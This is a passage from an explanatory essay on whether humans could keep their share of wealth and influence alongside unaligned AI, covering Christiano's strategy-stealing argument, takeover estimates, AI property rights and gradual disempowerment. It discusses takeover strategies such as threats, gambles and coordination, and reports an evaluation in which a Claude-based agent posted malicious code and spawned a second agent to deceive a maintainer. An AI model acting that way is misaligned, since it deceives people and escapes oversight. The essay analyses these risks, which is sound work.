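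The small side may be able to spy on the large side more easily than the large side can spy on it, and the choice of a number would then no longer be secret. Taylor points out that the main theorem doesn't have this problem, because each group needs only as much secrecy and coordination as the other side has.

The theorem's conditions are hard to meet in practice. The total has to be fixed, but a war can destroy much of what the sides are fighting over. Symmetry requires a dollar to be as useful to people as it is to AI. People also have to know the AI's strategy in a form they can use. Taylor noted that the best way to gain resources depends on circumstances such as location. If an AI gets rich from a lithium deposit next to its factory, a group with no lithium has to copy how the AI found the opportunity, and Taylor did not think it was obvious how to do that.

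### Why the influence has to be flexible

An unaligned AI might know exactly what it wants, while people are still working out what they want in the long run. Christiano's argument is therefore about flexible influence, such as money or computing power, which people can hold now and decide how to use later. Paperclips are not flexible in this sense, because they are useful only to someone who wants them.

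To keep their remaining share of influence, people only have to match the strategies an AI uses to gain more. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* considers an AI that receives 10% of humanity's influence and uses it all to make paperclips. People have lost that 10% for good, but making paperclips doesn't help the AI take the other 90%. People can usually use the strategies that would help it do so, because influence is helpful for almost any goal.

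But some strategies increase the AI's influence in ways that people could never want to copy. For example, an AI might gain influence if everyone died. The post suggests that people could still apply the reasoning behind such a plan to plans of their own. This would help them find clever strategies, but it wouldn't protect them from the original plan.

### How the assumption can fail

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. He thinks the most important is that people may lack AI that serves them. If developers can build highly capable AI but can't choose its goals, building it is a good strategy only for someone who already shares those goals.

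Even AI that serves people may be at a disadvantage, for instance because it waits for human approval. A one-time handicap barely reduces a large majority share. If people started with 99% but gained only half as much influence per dollar as the AI competing with them, they would have 49.5 units of influence to its 1, or about 98% of the total. A handicap that slowed their growth every year would reduce their share far more.

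People might also fail to understand the AI's strategy, or understand it but be unable to carry it out. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* gives the example of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go by searching a huge number of possible continuations. A human player can understand this method but can't search that many moves. More detailed knowledge can make up for a lack of skill. For example, a fund with a competitor's code and data could copy the competitor's trades without employing any machine learning engineers. The post therefore describes research into how AI systems reach their decisions as a way to help people compete.

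Other failures come from human weaknesses. People need food and clean air, so an AI that needs neither could threaten to release a plague, and people couldn't make the same threat in return. But AI needs electricity and chips, so it isn't certain which side would be easier to harm. People are also open to persuasion, and it may be easier to persuade them to support some goals than others.

A minority with little to lose may take risks that a majority would not. Suppose a gamble has a 10% chance of destroying everything and a 90% chance of raising the AI's share from 1% to 5%. The AI's average share would rise from 1% to 4.5%, while the human average would fall from 99% to 85.5%. Humans can't respond with a similar gamble, because they have 99% and could gain at most one percentage point.

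An AI might also use methods that most people reject. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports one of Christiano's examples, from a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. An agent based on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on the software site GitHub. It then created a second agent, which posed as a user of the product to convince the code's maintainer that the request was reasonable. People can commit this kind of fraud too, but laws and conscience stop most of them.

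AI systems may also coordinate better than people, who often disagree about their goals. Taylor's theorem requires each human group to be as large and as united as the AI side, though it doesn't require all humans to act together. This seems manageable if a united AI bloc has 1% of the world's resources, but if the bloc has 25%, people would need three united groups that each controlled a quarter of the world's resources, about as much as the largest national economy.

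Finally, people spend money on things other than long-term influence, such as holidays and health care. Suppose the AI invests all of its 1% for the long run and people invest a tenth of their 99%, or 9.9%. The total invested is 10.9%, and the AI's 1% is about 9% of that total. The effect is much larger if the AI starts with more.

| Fraction of their resources that people invest | AI's share of investment if it starts with 1% | AI's share of investment if it starts with 10% |
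|---|---|---|
| All | 1% | 10% |
| Half | 2% | 18% |
| A tenth | 9% | 53% |
| A hundredth | 50% | 92% |

Christiano thought this might give unaligned AI a one-time advantage but would not change the basic dynamics. Wei Dai found this too glib, because if people would conclude after careful thought that they should have cared more about the distant future, they could lose much of that future's value even from a one-time advantage.

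Christiano replied that he did worry about people neglecting the long term, particularly that they might hand resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed a good idea at the time. That is worse than not competing at all. In the example, if people gave the AI another 9.9% of the world's resources out of what they would otherwise have spent, its share of long-term investment would rise from 9% to 52%.

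Dai's broader objection came from their debate about correctable AI. Dai thought it unjustified to treat the assumption as a default until Christiano explained how such AI could stay competitive. Dai suggested treating it as a goal for researchers to work towards. Christiano replied that he had meant it as a premise for other arguments, such as one that a particular AI design would turn out acceptably. He agreed that the research goal could use a better name.

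### Stopping a minority instead of copying it

Dai also pointed out that if people could not make the assumption true, they might do better to prevent unaligned AI from arising, for example through an agreement between governments. Even after an unaligned AI existed, a majority with 99% of the resources could try to shut it down. If that worked, the majority would not have to copy the AI's threats, such as a threat to release a plague.

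This option is much better early on. If *m* is 2 in the contest function from the section on influence, a side with 1% of the resources has about a 0.01% chance of beating a united opponent with the other 99%. A side with 30% has about a 16% chance against a united opponent with 70%.

Both figures depend on people knowing they have an opponent and agreeing to act against it. An AI that kept its goals secret could attack first, and if it had a weapon that could kill nearly everyone, the size of the human majority might not matter. Shutting the AI down also does more harm if hospitals and power grids have come to depend on it. The reply is therefore strongest when the AI is small, visible and easy to replace.

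### How much newcomers have captured before

Forecasters can look at how much earlier newcomers took instead of reasoning about strategies. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) did this for AI more capable than humans, using reference classes, which are sets of past events that resemble the one being predicted. It estimated that such AI would control 5% to 60% of the resources now available to humans, with an average of about 16% to 26%, depending on how the figures are combined. Its average estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2070 was about 0.03% to 4%.

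For each class, Freitas-Groff collected several measures and weighted them by how informative they seemed. The estimates in the table are for the first 50 years after the newcomer arrives.

| Reference class | What the figure measures | Range | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species much more intelligent than earlier ones | Share of resources captured | Almost 0 to 50% | 6% |
| Governments and companies | Share of resources controlled | 5% to 50% | 20% |
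| Major inventions | Chance that an invention transforms society | 1% to 18% | 14% |
| AI systems so far | Share of the economy, if trends continue | 34% to 69% | 31% |

Freitas-Groff gave the species class the most weight. Humans use about half of the world's land, but their share is far smaller by other measures. Other apes and primates are also intelligent but have not taken over, so Freitas-Groff also divided the human figures by eight, the number of great ape species, and by 450, the number of primate species.

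| Measure | Humans | Average great ape species | Average primate species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land used | 50% | 6.3% | 0.11% |
| Earth's surface used | 15% | 1.9% | 0.03% |
| Animal biomass, including livestock | 4% | 0.5% | 0.009% |

The result depends mostly on whether advanced AI would resemble humans or a typical primate. Treating it as a typical primate seems hard to justify if the concern is that AI will surpass people in the abilities that let people surpass other apes. How quickly AI would capture its share is also uncertain. Humans took tens of thousands of years to capture theirs. Freitas-Groff gave equal weight to AI moving at that pace, which would give it almost nothing in 50 years, and to AI moving much faster.

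The other classes also have problems. People run governments and companies, so it's unclear what these organisations have taken from individuals. The figure for inventions is a probability rather than a share. In the row for AI, the average is below the bottom of the range, which is impossible if both describe the same set of estimates. Freitas-Groff calls the work rough and recommends it as a starting point.

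The estimates also count resources that AI controls on people's behalf. Freitas-Groff notes that a takeover in this broad sense could even increase human potential. If AI came to control 20% of resources, but all of that 20% passed the reasons and take-back tests, the human share of control would not have fallen.

The comparison with other species still illustrates what happens when the strategy-stealing assumption fails. Early humans began with a tiny share of the world's resources. Other animals had a much larger share, but it did not protect them because they could not copy human weapons or farms. By contrast, people who felt threatened by a powerful company could found another one.

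### Christiano's estimates in 2026

Seven years after publishing the argument, Christiano said in the first of a series of lectures in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (quoted in Wells 2026, *Driverless*). By takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would "call the shots", and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. He put the risk over those three years at roughly 50% if development continued as fast as possible, and hoped that governments would lower it by slowing development.

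In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview published on 16 November, Christiano said the risk of AI takeover over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers moved at full speed without precautions. He also saw about a one in three chance of superintelligence, meaning AI much better than humans at almost everything, within a year if development did not slow. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Christiano sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and its safety committee, but stressed that he was speaking as a private citizen.

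These are one expert's judgements, and they concern takeover as an event. They don't predict how the human share of control would change beforehand.

They are also compatible with the 2019 argument, under which people would keep a lasting majority only if they had AI that served them as well as unaligned AI served its own goals. According to Patel, Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. He hopes AI systems will help find a solution as they become more capable. Until then, a human group that built its own superintelligence to match an unaligned AI might only create another competitor.

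## Whether humans can keep their share by owning capital

If people own every AI system, they can stop working and still receive all the income the economy produces. They would not have to match the strategies of unaligned AI, because no AI would have wealth of its own. This works only if the law keeps treating AI systems as property and somebody enforces that law for owners who no longer work.

### The hopeful case

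In Overcoming Bias' *Prefer Law to Values*, Hanson compares people living among far more capable robots to retirees choosing a country to live in. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they mainly care whether the locals will respect their property. If robots keep the peace with people under the same law they use among themselves, Hanson expects people's "retirement income" to buy them a comfortable place in a very rich world. Overcoming Bias' *Seek Peace, Not Values* adds that modest savings today could support many descendants if property rights stay secure. At 5% a year after inflation, for example, $10,000 grows to about $1.3 million in a century.

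*Capital in the 22nd Century*, by Trammell and Patel, explains why owners of capital don't already receive nearly all income. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so adding tools without adding workers lowers the return on capital and raises wages. Capital's share of income in rich countries has therefore mostly stayed between 20% and 40%. Once robots can do all the work, new machines no longer need new workers, and the owners' share rises towards 100%. Nearly everything would eventually belong to the people who were richest at the transition or their heirs, especially those who saved the most.

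Poor countries would also stop catching up with rich ones. Trammell and Patel credit this point to the economists Korinek and Stiglitz, who argued that catch-up growth depends on employing underused workers more productively. All of this would be bad for equality, but the human share of wealth would stay at 1 because every owner would be a person.

In a more optimistic scenario, robots provide wealth for people as oil does for Norway. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* quotes another blog's best case, a much richer and more unequal Norway where everyone lives well but hardly anyone can change the wider world. Companies might have no human staff and still pay their profits to human shareholders, most of whom already know little about what their companies do.

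### How a growth gap lowers the share

Now suppose that AI systems do hold some wealth. Let people start with a share *h*₀ of the total, and let AI-held wealth grow faster than human-held wealth by *g* a year. After *t* years, AI-held wealth has grown e^(*gt*) times as much as human-held wealth, so the human share is

*h*₀ ÷ (*h*₀ + (1 − *h*₀)e^(*gt*))

The table shows what happens if people start with 99%.

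| Growth gap (*g*) | After 25 years | After 50 years | After 75 years | After 100 years | Years until the share is one half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98.7% | 98.4% | 97.9% | 97.3% | 460 |
| 5% | 96.6% | 89.0% | 70.0% | 40.0% | 92 |
| 20% | 40.0% | 0.4% | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% | 23 |

The decline starts slowly. With a 5% gap, the human share falls by ten percentage points in the first 50 years and by 49 in the next 50. Anyone watching only the share might see little to worry about for decades. The ratio of human wealth to AI wealth is a better warning sign, because it halves every 14 years from the start.

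People can get much richer while their share of wealth falls. If their own wealth grew by 5% a year and AI-held wealth by 10%, they would be about 99 times as rich by the time their share fell to one half.

If AI systems own nothing, *h*₀ is 1 and the human share stays at 1 whatever the value of *g*. But the formula leaves out transfers between people and AI systems, such as taxes, theft and the agency rents that an AI fund manager might keep. Those rents could give AI systems their first wealth even if people began with all of it.

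### What sets the gap

The gap depends on what each side earns, how much of it each side reinvests, and how much the government taxes. Suppose everyone earns 10% a year, AI systems reinvest all of it, and people spend 40% of theirs. Human-held wealth then grows by 6% a year and AI-held wealth by 10%, so *g* is 4% and people lose their majority after about 115 years. If AI systems earned 15%, *g* would be 9% and people would lose their majority after 51 years. A 40% tax on AI systems' returns could close the gap in the first example, and a 60% tax could close it in the second.

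AIs that own capital would not necessarily earn higher returns than human owners. Trammell and Patel expect AI to give equally good investment advice to everyone with the same budget, which would make personal skill irrelevant. Large investors would still have an advantage, because some of the best investments have high fixed costs or exclude the public. Private firms' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%, and ordinary savers usually can't buy into them.

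Many people's wealth is also in assets, such as a cheap house, that don't help to produce chips, robots or energy. Real estate makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and about 42% of Americans own no stocks. But a rich person would have the same advantages as a rich AI, so these facts mostly help to predict which people will fall behind, rather than whether humans as a group will.

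### Whether AI systems may own property

An AI system normally needs legal personhood to own anything in its own name, and several US states have ruled out personhood for AI. *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) reports that Idaho, North Dakota and Utah enacted laws against it between 2022 and 2024. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a bill in March 2026 by 94 votes to 2, and legislators in five other states had proposed similar ones. James (2026) reports in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* that a Kentucky legislator announced another such bill in September.

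Ohio's H.B. 469 would prohibit AI systems from owning property and from holding a leadership position in a business (Strohacker, 2025, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*). The second ban matters because companies are already legal persons and can own property. An AI system that ran a company could therefore control the company's property even if it were barred from owning any.

Supporters of these laws have mostly talked about status. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* quotes an Idaho legislator who didn't want children to be "inferior to artificial intelligences". *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) objects to treating AI systems as persons, whether like humans or like corporations, and recommends that natural persons stay in control. The Regulatory Review's article considers the laws premature, because they close the question for good while research on AI consciousness continues.

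Personhood could also appeal to human owners. *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (Solum, 2026) summarises a paper by Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank that treats personhood as a form of limited liability. AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner could divide a business among many of them, each with too little money to pay for any harm it caused. Requiring each entity to hold some capital would then do little good. Demand for AI personhood might therefore come from people who want to avoid lawsuits, years before any AI system asks to own property.

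### Market selection

Economists have studied who ends up with the wealth when investors differ. The market selection hypothesis holds that markets gradually move wealth to the investors with the most accurate beliefs. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, showed that under certain conditions only two traits determine who survives, patience and accurate beliefs. A companion paper, *The Market Organism* by Blume and Easley (2006), combines them in a survival index:

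survival index = ln *β* − *D*

Here *β* measures patience. In the paper's main example it is the fraction of wealth that an investor reinvests each period. *D* measures how far the investor's beliefs are from the truth, and is 0 if those beliefs are exactly right. If an investor has a lower index than somebody else, the consumption of the investor with the lower index eventually falls towards zero.

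Suppose that each year one of two assets pays out, asset A with a probability of 60% and asset B with a probability of 40%. AI investors know this and divide their money accordingly. Human investors think the chances are equal and put half in each. For the human investors,

*D* = 0.6 × ln(0.6 ÷ 0.5) + 0.4 × ln(0.4 ÷ 0.5) ≈ 0.02

If both reinvest the same fraction of their wealth, their indices also differ by 0.02, which in this example is the long-run average of *g* in the wealth-share formula. Starting from 99% of the wealth, the human investors would hold half after about 230 years.

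Human investors can make up for the mistake by reinvesting more of their wealth. If they reinvested 97% each year and the AI investors 95%, the human investors would have a very slightly higher index. Despite being wrong every year, they would eventually own nearly all the wealth.

The result depends on strong assumptions. Markets must be complete, meaning investors can trade on every possible outcome, and Blume and Easley found that selection can fail when they are not. The economy's total output must also stay within fixed limits. Blume and Easley note that the conclusions still hold if output grows slowly but may fail if it grows too quickly, and many people expect very rapid growth from advanced AI.

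Other economists have found further exceptions:

- *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (2008) concludes that selection is extremely slow, and that small differences in preferences can let a badly mistaken investor dominate.
- Borovička (2020), in *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics with Heterogeneous Beliefs under Recursive Preferences*, finds that less accurate investors can survive or even take over under a broad range of plausible assumptions. As QuantEcon's *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics under Recursive Preferences* explains, these preferences separate people's dislike of risk from their willingness to postpone consumption.
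- In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Non-Ergodicity and Wealth Inequality* (2020), investors die and new ones arrive, so those with accurate beliefs often die before they can get rich.

This last exception would offer people little reassurance if AI investors did not die, because a system that kept its money for centuries could collect gains that a well-informed person would not live to see.

Even if AI systems could own nothing, selection would continue among people. Trammell and Patel expect wealth to go to those who save the most and whose investments come closest to the Kelly rule, which is to maximise the expected logarithm of one's wealth. The 60–40 split in the two-asset example follows this rule.

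### Landowners in the Industrial Revolution

In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, Beren Millidge (2024) doubts that owners can keep their position during an economic revolution. Before the Industrial Revolution, landowning aristocrats held most of the capital and controlled politics. They were well placed to make the huge investments that factories and railways needed, but within 100 to 200 years they had become a minor force. Duvenaud made the same comparison in his interview with Wiblin, adding that kings had once owned everything and still ended up as figureheads.

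A modest difference in growth rates could have caused the fall in landowners' share of wealth. If their share had, hypothetically, fallen from 90% to 10% over 150 years, other people's wealth would have needed to grow only about 3% a year faster than theirs.

Millidge gives several reasons for the aristocrats' decline that might apply to people who own today's capital. One is that new kinds of capital appeared, such as factories, which earned more than farmland and were easier to expand. The future equivalents might be computing power or AI systems. Diversifying through index funds may not solve this problem, because they mostly hold established companies, while much of the growth comes from new ones. Successful start-ups may also need little outside money, which leaves most of the gains with their founders.

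Another reason is that owners rarely capture all the value their capital creates. A landlord who has always rented to farmers would not know how much a factory could earn on the same site. If the landlord charges £100 a year and the factory makes £180 before rent, the industrialist keeps £80. Millidge expects AI agents to build up their own capital from such gains, even if people start out owning all the capital and charge monopoly prices for it.

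Small losses also add up, as agency rents do. If the original owners lose 1% of their share in each round of growth, it halves in 69 rounds. If a round is the time the economy takes to double, 69 rounds take about 1,600 years at 3% annual growth, but only about 180 years at 30%.

Finally, owners may be unable to follow what their companies do, so they could lose control well before they lost legal ownership of the assets.

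The economic record partly supports the comparison. Trammell and Patel put natural resources' share of world income at about 5%, far less than in the distant past. Anyone who held only land would have received a shrinking share of income as the rest of the economy grew. But British landowners often owned the coal under their fields and the ground under expanding towns, so some profited from industry. Some aristocrats lost their position for reasons largely unrelated to investment returns, such as revolutions, land reform and inheritance taxes. Neither Millidge nor Duvenaud gives figures for how aristocrats' share of wealth changed, so their comparison can't show how much each cause mattered.

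It is also unclear how badly the families did. In replies to *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter objects that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Another answers that this counts only the survivors, and argues that if landed rentiers were even a tenth as large a share of the population as they once were, Britain would have about 68,000 of them, compared with roughly 1,500 nobles today. Others mention the French royal family and the Qing dynasty, whose wealth didn't save them.

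The main weakness of the analogy is that aristocrats did not own the industrialists, who were free to own what they built. Trammell and Patel expect future entrepreneurs to be "pieces of capital, owned and passed down", so a new AI-run company would enrich whoever owned its founder. In that case, Millidge's points about new kinds of capital and index funds explain why some people would lose to other people, but they explain a fall in the human share only if AI systems can keep what they earn.

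One LessWrong commenter replies that aristocrats would probably have kept most of their share if a matching share of industrialists and workers had been devoted to enriching them, as faithful AI systems would be to their owners. This is close to the strategy-stealing argument. A comment under Trammell and Patel's essay agrees with Millidge and predicts that AI systems will have better information than human investors and that the human share of capital will fall to roughly zero.

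### Whether a state would protect owners it doesn't need

All of these calculations assume that people keep their legal title. Duvenaud thinks they might not. He describes a small group of people who formally own a machine economy hundreds or thousands of times larger than today's, without producing anything or understanding how it works. It is unclear why whoever runs that economy would keep respecting their claims. The oil states that Kulveit and colleagues use as evidence suggest that rulers listen less to people whose work and taxes they don't need.

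Even a small risk of losing everything is serious over a long period. If there is a 1% chance each year that a government or the AI systems themselves seize human property, people have only a 37% chance of still owning it after a century. By comparison, a growth gap of 1% a year would lower their share only from 99% to 97% over that century.

Duvenaud also expects politics to get harsher. Today one person's earnings rarely reduce another's, but if everyone lived on payments from a fixed fund, each group would gain by arguing that others deserved less. Millions of people without jobs would have time to protest, and a government that no longer needed their work could more easily restrict their movements.

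Human property may be more secure than this, for several reasons. Hanson's argument depends on AI systems needing property law for their own dealings, so that taking people's property would weaken rules they also rely on. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), the host describes Assadi's scenario, in which AI systems and people work together for decades while each is better at some tasks. AI systems therefore become part of the human property system before they take over nearly all the work, and people then live on income from land and companies. But societies have often taken property from one group while protecting it for everyone else, and AI systems could do the same to humans.

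Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, point out that nearly every developed country already supports many people whose labour it doesn't value highly, including elderly and disabled people. They explain that such support can last because each rich citizen pays taxes partly to avoid punishment by a legal system that the others fund. This is evidence that governments can pay people they don't need. But the people who do the work today have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves, which gives them a reason to sympathise that AI systems would not have.

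Trammell and Patel also suggest that, even after their work had lost its value, people might keep a say in politics if they could still do enough damage to make others listen. A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* replied under the essay that biological weapons, one of the essay's examples, mostly endanger people. A state that ran largely on machines would have less to fear from such weapons, and would have a reason to see a large, free population as a danger.

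Norway is the optimists' best example, since it has shared its oil wealth widely for decades. But it was already a democracy when it found the oil, and it still needs its citizens to run it. This suggests that people should secure strong institutions before they lose their bargaining power.

### Competition for land and energy

Even owners whose property is secure could be unable to afford things in limited supply. Duvenaud expects a long comfortable period in which goods get cheaper and the machine economy keeps growing. He thinks the danger comes later, when land or energy becomes scarce and people have to compete with machines for it. He imagines the rest of society regarding a family on an acre of land as "criminally decadent", because the same land and energy could support millions of digital minds. Hanson accepts a milder version of the problem, in which the descendants of richer people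 outbid others for houses with sea views.

If land prices rise in line with total wealth, the amount of land people can buy falls with their share of that wealth. In the example with a 5% gap, their share drops from 99% to 40% in a century, so their savings would buy only about 40% as much land as before, even if they bought far more of everything else.

Landowners would be in a better position. Trammell and Patel expect natural resources' share of income to stay low for a long time, but to approach 100% if solar panels and robot factories eventually fill the world. People who still owned land then would benefit from its scarcity, as aristocrats did before factories. But they would have to keep their land through the period when other investments paid more, and the state would have to keep taxes on it low enough for them to hold on to it.

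### Proposals for keeping the share up

Trammell and Ho compare methods of spreading the income from automation, looking at how much control each gives people over the capital itself. Each method has a weakness as a way to preserve the human share.

| Proposal | What people control | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Basic income: the state pays everyone cash | Their votes on taxes and payments | The state can stop paying if votes lose their force |
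| Sovereign wealth fund: the state owns capital and distributes the dividends | The state's shares, through their votes | Whoever controls the state controls the fund |
| Basic capital: the state gives everyone assets, such as shares | Their own shares, even if the company moves abroad | People may sell the shares or invest badly |
| Basic capital with kill switches | Machines that they can shut down or even destroy | A mistake or an attack could disable vital services |

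Trammell and Ho include kill switches mainly as an extreme example of the idea. The switches would let people withdraw machines from the economy, much as strikers withdraw their labour.

Under the wealth-share formula, a public fund that pays out all its earnings also loses share when AI-held wealth grows, because the fund itself does not grow. If people held 99% of all wealth in such a fund and spent every payment, while AI-held wealth grew by 10% a year, they would lose their majority in 46 years. To keep its share, the fund would have to reinvest enough to grow as fast as AI-held wealth, which might leave people with little to live on for some time. However, a large fund could buy into private companies that exclude small savers.

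Taxes on AI income could directly slow the growth of AI-held wealth, but capital can move to countries with lower taxes. Trammell and Patel consider an investor with equal amounts in two countries. If one country raises its taxes and the investor puts all new money into the other, the capital there doubles in about a decade when returns are 5% a year, and within a year when returns are 100%. Governments can put pressure on tax havens today because their economies are small. In 2010 the United States threatened foreign banks with a 30% tax on payments unless they reported their American customers. A country that attracted most of the world's robots might soon be too powerful to threaten.

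Some taxes meant to reduce inequality among people could lower the human share. Trammell and Patel recommend taxing large inheritances, partly because this does less to discourage saving than other taxes on capital do. An AI system that never dies leaves no inheritance, so the tax would fall only on human fortunes. Land and other natural resources can't be moved abroad to avoid tax, but at present taxing them could raise at most about 5% of income.

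Another option is to require wealthy owners to spend a minimum amount each year. American foundations already have to spend 5% of their assets, but a 5% rule would hardly slow the growth of AI owners' wealth if their returns were many times higher. Trammell and Patel also warn that owners might meet the requirement by spending on research or other things that resemble investment.

The most direct approach is to stop AI systems from owning anything. Millidge would go further and prevent the creation of independent AI populations that can copy themselves, trade and support themselves financially. Millidge thinks companies have little reason to build such systems because obedient ones are more useful. A commenter disagrees, arguing that employees are worth more if they can pursue long-term goals. Millidge doubts that a ban could last forever and hopes mainly to gain time. People could evade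 a ban by holding assets on an AI's behalf, and a country that allowed AI ownership might attract business from countries that didn't.

Banning AI ownership could also make conflict more likely. In AXRP's *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), the legal scholar Peter Salib argues that letting AI systems make contracts, hold property and sue people would reduce the risk that they attack humanity, because an AI that can earn what it wants has less reason to take it by force.

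Whether people do better by letting AI systems own property depends on the growth gap. Suppose that under a ban on AI ownership, people own everything but face a 1% chance each year of losing it all. Their expected share after a century is 37%. Suppose also that allowing AI ownership would halve the annual risk, but people would start with 99% and their share would then shrink. Their expected share after a century would be 59% with a growth gap of 1%, which is better than under the ban, but 24% with a gap of 5%, which is worse.

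## Whether a smaller share of a larger total is a loss

If output grows 1,000-fold while the human share of it falls from 100% to 1%, people have ten times as much as before. In general, if output grows by a factor *G* and people keep a share *s* of it, the amount they have is multiplied by *G* × *s*. With a 1% share, people have more than before only if output grows more than 100-fold.

If the total grows 1,000-fold while people's share of it falls from 100% to 1%, they end up with ten times as much as they had before. This is still far less than the 1,000 times as much they would have had by keeping everything, but that comparison is fair only if people could have had the growth without giving up the share.

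The tenfold gain is also an average. Suppose the poorer 90% of people used to receive half of all output and now receive 1% of the part that goes to humans. If the original output was 1, their total falls from 0.5 to 0.1, a fifth of what they had, although humanity as a whole is ten times richer.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues describe relative disempowerment, in which people stay wealthy but their share of the total shrinks. They imagine people living on capital income, redistribution or a basic income while the economy looks healthy by the usual statistics. Eventually almost all economic activity might serve AI operations, such as huge computing centres running calculations that mean nothing to people. Kulveit and colleagues consider this an enormous loss of human potential even if nobody's quality of life falls.

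In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is still rich. AI systems might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Companies might also stop maintaining the supply chains that people depend on once human customers are a small part of the market. People might have too little to eat even if entertainment, including endless virtual worlds, could still be cheap.

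Kulveit and colleagues illustrate relative disempowerment in culture with the example of many Indigenous peoples in North America. Modern tools have helped Indigenous artists make more elaborate traditional work and reach more people, but their cultures are marginal within the states around them. The example fits the outcome of relative disempowerment, but conquest and the loss of land, which were absolute losses, did much to make these peoples marginal. Their history therefore doesn't show that a group can lose its relative position painlessly.

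Absolute disempowerment in culture would mean that people could no longer understand or benefit from most of it, or that it harmed them. Harmful ideologies have always needed living human followers, which limits the damage they can do. An ideology that spread among AI systems would not have this limit.

Relative disempowerment can also turn into absolute disempowerment. In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues base on work by the economists Korinek and Suh, wages rise as automation spreads and then collapse before machines can do every task. Anyone tracking only absolute income would see it rise until the collapse began.

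Arguments about AI risk often blur the difference between a smaller share and an absolute loss. In a 2024 comment on *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, Matthew Barnett objected that the paper's definition of disempowerment didn't distinguish a world where people receive less than 1% of income but live very well from much worse outcomes. The author replied that the argument was mainly about perpetual oppression or extinction, and that both kinds of outcome were significant but differed ethically in important ways.

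### Goods in fixed supply

Growth cannot produce more of everything. Take someone who always spends a fraction *a* of their income on land and the rest on manufactured goods. If the price of land rises 1,000-fold, in line with total output, and other prices stay the same, a person with ten times the income can buy ten times as many manufactured goods but only a hundredth as much land. A standard economic formula for combining the two gives

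change in living standard = 10^(1 − *a*) × 0.01^*a* = 10^(1 − 3*a*)

| Fraction of income spent on land | Living standard compared with before |
|---|---|
| 5% | 7.1 times as high |
| 20% | 2.5 times as high |
| 33% | About the same |
| 50% | About a third as high |

Suppose people's income rose tenfold. If scarce goods took about 5% of their spending, which is natural resources' present share of world income, they would keep most of the gain. If scarce goods took more than a third, they would be worse off than before.

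The formula may be too optimistic, because it lets people make up for lost land with more manufactured goods, which can't replace food. It may also be too pessimistic, because the price of the land people want need not rise with total output if AI systems prefer sunny deserts or build in space. The fixed-supply argument is therefore strong only if people and AI systems want the same scarce things.

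A smaller share is more clearly a loss when it is a share of seats of authority. A parliament with 100 seats still has 100 when the country is 1,000 times richer, so growth doesn't replace any of the seats lost by a group that goes from 100 to one. However, a constitution can reserve seats for people whatever happens to their income, as long as someone enforces it.

### Safety and the fraction of influence

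In a conflict, people's absolute wealth would matter less than their wealth relative to their opponent's. If each side's chance of winning follows the contest function, multiplying both sides' resources by the same number doesn't change those chances. People with 1% of the resources would have the same small chance against a united opponent whether they were ten times richer than today or ten times poorer.

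Christiano worries about even modest agency rents, partly because a competitor that had grown rich on them might later fight people militarily or compete with them for scarce resources. He sees a loss even without conflict, because people care about their share of influence over the future as well as their wealth.

Carlier and Davidson were not sure why people should care about their share of influence rather than the total amount they have. Their best guess was that the share affects the total, since resources are finite and one party gains influence at another's expense. This is true of some kinds of influence, such as the power to decide whether anyone settles Mars. That power does not grow with the economy, so a smaller share of it means less influence. But people with a smaller share of a growing economy can still buy and build more than before, at least until resources run short. Christiano's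 statement is therefore most convincing for decisions that bind everyone, and for the distant future, when growth may have reached its limits.

*People must remain in control of the future*, which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote with OpenAI in November 2026, also uses a relative standard, calling for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* takes the bleaker view that humans would be unlikely to survive for long once AI systems controlled the future and a growing share of its real resources.

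Weakness alone doesn't cause an attack. One person is far weaker than everyone else combined, and Luxembourg is far weaker than France, but laws protect the person and treaties protect Luxembourg. Some who expect a peaceful decline in human control think laws could protect people from AI systems in the same way. Sceptics answer that chimpanzees could never have drawn up a law to keep humans out of their forests. A low share of control indicates how much people would depend on such protection, but not how likely the protection is to fail.

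### Values that are soon satisfied

If land stays cheap and there is never any conflict, whether the fall to 1% is a serious loss depends on how much people value additional resources. The table compares three ways value could depend on *x*, the amount of resources people have, with today's amount equal to 1.

| Kind of value | Today (*x* = 1) | 1% of the larger total (*x* = 10) | All of the larger total (*x* = 1,000) | Break-even chance |
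|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: *x* | 1 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Logarithmic: log₁₀ *x* | 0 | 1 | 3 | 33% |
| Soon satisfied: *x* ÷ (*x* + 1) | 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.999 | 82% |

The last column concerns a choice between ten times today's resources for certain and a gamble. If the gamble succeeds, people keep the whole larger total, and if it fails, they stay at today's level. Someone with linear values would take the gamble with a 1% chance of success. Someone whose values are easily satisfied would want better than four-to-one odds in its favor, because ten times today's resources already gives them most of what they could want.

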